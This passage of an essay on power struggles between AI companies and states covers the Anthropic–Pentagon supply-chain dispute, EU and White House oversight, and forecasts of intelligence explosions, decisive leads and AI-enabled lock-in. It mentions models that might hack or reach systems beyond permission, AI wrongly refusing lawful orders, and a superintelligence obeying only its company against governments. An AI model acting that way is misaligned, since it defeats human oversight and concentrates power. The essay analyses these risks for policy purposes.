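The US government also found SpaceX hard to replace. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA used to take astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and judged most of them too important to cancel. The European Union signed a contract for its own satellite network in December 2024 and expects it to be ready around 2030, eight years after Russia's invasion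 of Ukraine.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a dispute over its contract with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), he relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, which reached opposite results on the same facts.

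In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. The law it considered concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

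On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also noted that Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic believed a possible military operation would break its terms of use. They thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

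Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and in mid-November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still advised contractors that using Anthropic's models exposed them to legal risk. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, but many may drop Claude without waiting for an order. Suppose an engineering company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on Pentagon contracts. It could keep Claude for the other 950, but then it would have to run two AI systems and make sure that none of Claude's output reached the Pentagon. If it decides to avoid that trouble by replacing Claude everywhere, Anthropic loses 1,000 users instead of 50.

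Neither side has given way. Anthropic kept its limits, and its revenue grew fast enough that losing the contract hardly mattered. The Pentagon kept its ban, but it was slow to stop using Claude, which was supporting operations in Iran. It set a deadline of 30 September for ending all work with Anthropic, almost seven months after the designation, even though it already had contracts with three competitors.

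National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. This matters for the anti-coup safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, because a model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also refuse a lawful one by mistake. If the appeals court's reading stands, the Pentagon could treat that possibility as a reason to exclude the supplier.

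### Europe's unused powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, whose current revenue is about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission has barely begun to use these powers, and does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model's withdrawal.

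A company can respond to European regulators by keeping its products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text from EU customers, citing unpredictable regulators. The threat would be more serious if European businesses needed the latest model to compete.

The Commission also has to find out what has gone wrong. The act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that it is legally uncertain which incidents this covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, and it has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The power to withdraw a model is of little use to a regulator if the company decides what counts as an incident.

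### The White House accord

The American government has mostly asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Musk's AI company) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised controls to stop their models from hacking or accessing systems they shouldn't, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

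The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, does have legal powers and is separately investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the commission will compel testimony and documents.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects, including the control of models.

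CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed with officials to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The companies accepted no penalties for missing these dates, and the government did not have to pass a law to get their promises. If an auditor finds a model unsafe, the accord leaves it to the company's own board to make the managers fix it.

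Officials have been more forceful when dealing with one company at a time. In June, besides the export order against two of Anthropic's models, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead, partly because such deals are less open and less stable than laws.

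### When a company asks for rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued on 30 November 2026 that voluntary measures are no longer enough. His proposal resembles OpenAI's suggested limits, but he would give regulators the power to enforce them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a model's training, its use inside the company, and its release.

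Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company builds a much more capable model. During that time the company could use the model for safety work but not to develop its successors. An expert agency could extend the wait, and could also stop companies from passing certain levels of capability until their safeguards improve. He does not say what those levels should be.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

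David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called this regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. His main evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would cover any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* puts the training of today's leading models at about $10^{27}$, a hundred times as many. Sacks expects the bill's lower threshold to burden start-ups, including those that only adapt somebody else's open model.

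His objection to the number is a good one. An Nvidia H100 chip can do perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second in training, so a model at the threshold needs

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 7 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, this costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and it will probably get cheaper. But the threshold alone is weak evidence of a plot, because the EU already uses it to identify models that may pose a systemic risk. Congress could protect small companies and keep the rest of the proposal. California's frontier AI law, for example, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall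 St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop because regulators could block one only if the harm might exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Both complaints could be right, and both faults would benefit Anthropic, because rules that cover many small companies but rarely stop a large one favour companies that can afford lawyers.

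The timing of Amodei's essay does not prove much either way. OhmyNews notes that he published it as Google was catching up, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause carelessly, which a company would not ask for if it wanted only protection.

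A self-interested company can still support a useful law. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. But in 2022 the agency used its new authority to order the e-cigarettes of Juul off the market, although Philip Morris's parent company had paid $12.8 billion for a stake in Juul. (A court suspended the order, and the agency later withdrew it.)

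Other critics think the proposal is too weak, whatever the motives behind it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that people can't control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the principles but doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless somebody decides what happens when a model fails.

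### What decided these disputes

The four completed or continuing disputes had very different results.

| | What the company controlled | What the government could do | Who gave way | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | An army and the taxes of Bengal | Refuse loans, end its monopoly, take its territory | The company | 85 years |
| Ant Group | A payment app with about a billion users | Stop the share sale, fine the company, arrest its managers | The company | 10 days to lose the sale, two years for Ma to lose control |
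| SpaceX in Ukraine | Communications at the front | Ukraine could only ask, while Washington could pay or cancel contracts | Ukraine over Crimea, Musk over funding | Hours or days |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A model already in military use | Ban it from military contracts | Neither so far | Nine months and continuing |

The governments did best when they could withhold something the company needed without interrupting its service, and worst when punishing the company meant losing the service. Company size does not explain the results. Ant lost, even though investors in 2020 had expected it to be worth more than twice what SpaceX was worth in 2022.

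A government can usually hurt a company much faster than it can learn to do the company's work. Hegseth banned Claude in one day, but the Pentagon gave itself almost seven months to stop using it. The Crown avoided this problem in 1858 by taking over the East India Company's officials along with its territory. China didn't have to replace Ant's engineers because they kept working at the company. Precautions against depending on one AI supplier therefore help only if a government takes them before the dispute begins.

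Four famous cases are too few to show how often states win. They also leave out disputes that never became public because a minister dropped a demand, or a company complied, when they expected to lose. Public disputes are mostly those where one side misjudged the other or wanted to make a point.

### How superintelligence could change the result

These cases may make governments look stronger than they would be against a company with a superintelligence. Ma could not hide from the Chinese police, and the East India Company's officers, who had family in London, would not have marched on the city. A superintelligence would have no such ties. If it obeyed only the company, the company might be able to defend itself without asking any human employee to commit treason. The Pentagon could also choose from several models of similar quality and plan operations without any of them. A government with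 only one capable supplier would be closer to Ukraine's position, but it would depend on that supplier for most of its administration as well as its communications.

But the cases may also understate governments' power. The American government has treated Anthropic as an awkward supplier, not as a threat to the state. If officials thought a company was about to gain a decisive military advantage, they would be unlikely to wait while courts issued conflicting rulings. Parliament could take 85 years to bring the East India Company under control partly because the Company's army was thousands of miles away and didn't threaten Britain.

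Superintelligence might also remove the government's main handicap, which is its dependence on a company's staff. In 1859, the Crown could not stop 10,000 of the East India Company's former soldiers from going home. Officials who seized an AI company's models and chips would no longer need its staff if the AI was willing to work for them, and the models would remain available as long as someone kept the chips running.

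## How speed and concentration shape the outcome, and how long it would last

Officials can seize an AI company's models only if they realize in time that they need to. Parliament could act slowly against the East India Company, but a company with self-improving AI might turn from a useful supplier into an unbeatable rival between one election and the next.

Much of the disagreement about work and power stems from different expectations about how fast AI will advance and spread. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, and collapse if it is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI partly because they think it will take decades to spread. In that time, a country could build up a public fund, change its tax laws and train regulators, while competitors copied the leader's best ideas. An intelligence explosion, driven by AI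 that improves AI, would leave little time for any of this, so people would have to rely on the shares, laws and chips they already had. Most of the power might go to whoever was ahead when it started.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless governments and companies agree to slow down. They illustrate the pace by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy later thought that even a 24-hour limit on the real decision would have led to a much riskier choice. Elections would not speed up, so a president's four-year term would contain 40 years of technological change.

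MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on the supply of researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so companies could run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly that rate. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, allowing for discoveries getting harder to make and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, where companies can no longer increase the size of training runs, research effort still grows ten-million-fold.

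The calculation treats thinking as a substitute for experiments. But a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI scientists work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for this, which still leaves a wide margin. They also expect fields such as mathematics and computer science to make up for slower ones. In a struggle for power, though, it matters which fields speed up. A superintelligence might find flaws in a rival's software in an afternoon, but building and testing a new missile defence would still take time.

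### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path. If capability on some agreed measure doubles every $T$ months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{4/T}$$

If a leader is four months ahead of its rival and capability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 400 times as capable. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, a 400-fold gap might mean that the rival's AI can complete a day's work while the leader's can complete a project of more than a year and a half.

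This gap would take time to open. Suppose capability has been doubling every four months, and the leader then reaches the point where it doubles every two weeks. The rival reaches the same point four months later.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 1 | 8 times |
| 2 | 29 times |
| 3 | 110 times |
| 4 | about 400 times |

After four months the leader and the rival improve at the same rate, so the ratio between them stops growing. The rival and the leader's own government would therefore have only a month or two to react before the gap became very large.

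If progress kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening even if everyone followed the same growth path. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies that grow in proportion to $e^{t^2}$. If one is a year ahead, it is about 20 times as large as the other after one year and 150 times as large after two. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei describing a similar effect, in which "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

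### Why a large lead might not be decisive

Intelligence is only one of the things a company would need for a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals, so a company that is 400 times ahead on a test doesn't have 400 times as much power. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game as a sign of how far ability can outweigh numbers. But both sides started with the same pieces, whereas the less intelligent side in a war might start with nuclear weapons.

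Suppose a rival can launch 200 nuclear warheads, and the leader's AI designs a defence that stops 99% of them. Two would still get through, which most governments would consider unacceptable. The leader would have to be confident of stopping practically all of them without having tested the system in a real attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rival who expected the defence to work might strike before it was finished, so the most dangerous time could come before anyone had a decisive advantage.

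Deterrence also protects only those who have the weapons. It might keep China safe from an American superintelligence, but it would not protect Chile, or American voters if a company in California owned the superintelligence.

The time needed to build factories would also slow the leader down. Power plants and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in ten months. In a simple example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories that mostly build more factories double in number about every two and a half years. At that rate, the leader would have only about 10% more factories after the four months it took its AI to get 400 times ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could pay for themselves within six months, but even if the number of robots doubled that often, the leader would have only about 60% more robots after the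 same four months.

A rival might also erase the lead overnight by stealing the leader's model, which is a file that a spy could copy. The thief would still need chips to run it. If the leader had ten times as many, it could run ten times as many copies and would probably get ahead again. Better security would make theft harder and keep the model away from terrorists, but it would also leave more power with whoever held the model.

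### How close the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months.

Newer tests of particular skills have found longer lags. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, the best open model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was six to seven months behind. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. These tests measure narrower abilities, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown, but the lag in hacking matters more to a struggle for power than the average lag does.

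Even seven months is short by historical standards, since the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. The short lag makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also spreads dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The lag could also be misleading, because it covers only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best model for its own research might be much further ahead than outsiders knew. As the table shows, a four-month lag that is fairly harmless at today's pace could matter a great deal if progress sped up.

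### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Many inventions help a little with their own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved Xerox's engineers some trips to the library and so helped them design the next photocopier. That feedback stopped almost at once, but they think there is a roughly even chance that the feedback from AI helping to improve AI won't stop so quickly.

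Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what would make the difference. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which they improve, and $C$ the capability of the AI. The condition is

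$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript changes when the second rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The product of the other two elasticities measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

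Suppose $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is 0.5, and algorithms that are 1% more efficient make the AI 0.5% more capable. If each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. If each 1% gain speeds up discovery by 1.2%, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1, and the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual gain seems to have been about 9%. The open models in Epoch AI's May study were on average 8 points behind the best closed models. At 9% a point, a company with the best closed models would be about twice as productive at research as one with only open models,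 and at 15% a point, three times as productive.

So AI research doesn't seem to be sustaining its own acceleration yet, but the gain per point has been rising. Two of the researchers behind the estimate call it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress can also be fast without sustaining itself, as long as companies keep buying more chips.

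A shortage of data, chips for experiments or human judgment could still stop the feedback. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that AI agents will do best where testing an idea takes few resources, such as trying different prompts. They may do worse at improving the main stage of training, where testing a change at full scale takes a lot of resources. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work, in which case the company with the best score might gain little power outside its own laboratory.

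The developers' own figures show AI doing much more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, though AI can't yet design its own successor without people. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made that judgment. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the research would have been only about 35% faster. Help Net Security reported in September that people at OpenAI still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

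### How an institution could preserve itself

If somebody gained a decisive advantage, they might keep it for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible. They use "lock-in" for the point at which an important feature of the long-term future stops being uncertain and becomes very unlikely to change.

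Regimes have usually ended because foreigners invaded, rulers died, new technology favoured other values, or their own people rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI officials would not grow old, and they would not rebel if they were reliably loyal.

The institution would start by storing its goals. An AI that had discussed thousands of cases with the founders might be able to answer questions they never thought of, which a written constitution can't do. The institution could also correct errors by comparing digital copies. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in a billion. The institution could keep copies all over the world, so that no single earthquake or fire destroyed them all.

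It would then give every essential job to AI systems that shared its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think these systems would be easier to align than a superintelligence, because they would need to be only about as capable as people. An institution with no serious rivals could also take its time testing them.

The systems would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. To prevent such changes, the institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. It could restart the original AI to settle difficult questions. If it feared change enough, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress.

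Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. It could have an AI system watch every person on Earth, but Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to stop people from getting extremely destructive weapons or escaping into parts of space it didn't control. It could do all of this in stages. If it could expect to survive for a few decades, it could use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries.

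Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that the institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would keep those goals. They also worry about hacking, because one flaw in a centralised system might cause trouble everywhere at once. An alien civilisation could end the lock-in too, though probably not for billions of years.

### Property, constitutions and company charters

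Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of national constitutions last no more than 19 years, which corresponds to about a 3.6% chance of ending each year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million, some 50,000 times lower.

AI could remove some of that risk. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but it relies on people to enforce the ban. AI systems that refused to serve an unconstitutional government would make the ban much harder to break. They could protect a bad clause just as well, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest allowing a constitution to change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes.

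Even a voting rule can become unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if everyone has one vote and a court later decides that AI systems are people, most of the power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

Property could become safer than it has ever been. If loyal machines enforced a register of who owned what, and no government could give them other orders, nobody could confiscate Bridget's £50,000 or tax a trillionaire's fortune. Today death and the law both limit how long one person can control a fortune. English law, for instance, generally lets a private trust tie up property for no more than 125 years. A trust with AI trustees could reinvest its returns for ever, unless somebody kept the power to stop it. But the machines would protect property only if whoever set their goals wanted them to, and that person could instead use them to confiscate it permanently.

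Company charters would be harder to lock in, because a state can override them. A company could make a promise like OpenAI's abandoned cap on investors' returns more durable by appointing AI managers that would not break it, but a government could still change the law, seize the company's chips and replace the managers. The charter could become permanent only if the state was committed to protecting it or the company no longer needed the state.

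### Who would own space

A temporary lead in AI could also become a lasting lead in resources if the leader is the first to expand into space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, and asteroids and other planets have far more of many materials that are scarce here. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. A country that expanded into space could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone.

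Suppose two countries' space industries both double in size every year until they have used everything within reach. If one starts a year before the other, it ends up with two-thirds of the total. If it starts five years earlier, it gets 97%. The other country can't catch up later because nothing is left to claim.

Much of the law on space resources is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it doesn't settle who owns what a company mines there, and since 2015 American law has let American companies keep what they extract. MacAskill and Moorhouse want firm international rules early. If a grab for resources clearly broke the law, other countries would be more likely to stop it while they still could.

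At first a company would need a launch site and a government's permission, so it could hardly use space to escape from states. That would change once its machines could build more machines from what they mined in space. Governments on Earth might then find it very hard to tax a company whose factories were in the asteroid belt.

Other stars would offer far more, though any forecast about them is very speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a minute to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes out at 99% of the speed of light. They suspect that the first to settle a star system could defend it easily, perhaps with clouds of dust that would destroy fast-moving attackers. If so, the first claims might last indefinitely.

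### Doubts about permanence

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, names lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues published a much fuller case for lock-in the next year, but parts of it are still open to doubt.

They assume that one institution, or a coalition of most of the world's powers, already dominates the rest. If several countries had AI of similar quality, none could safely ban new ideas or stop inventing things, because the others would overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues answer that rivals could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Each country would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the shared system, which would be difficult for governments that spy on one another.

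People also cannot test an AI system for a thousand years before relying on it. Its supervisors could simulate many situations, but the ones most likely to change its goals might be ones nobody had imagined. Competition might also return in space. The economist Robin Hanson, who criticised Karnofsky's argument about lock-in, described in 1998 how colonists spreading between the stars might vary and compete, so that the values best at spreading prevailed. Finnveden and colleagues think error correction could keep distant colonies faithful to the original goals.

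Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may choose lock-in by setting up an institution whose goals they could never change. But they argue that if there is some fixed chance of lock-in each year, it will probably happen eventually, because a society has to avoid it every year and can't undo it once it happens.

These doubts are a much stronger objection to predictions of a million years than to predictions of a hundred. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would almost certainly collapse within ten thousand years, but it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, which is longer than Bridget's grandson can expect to live.
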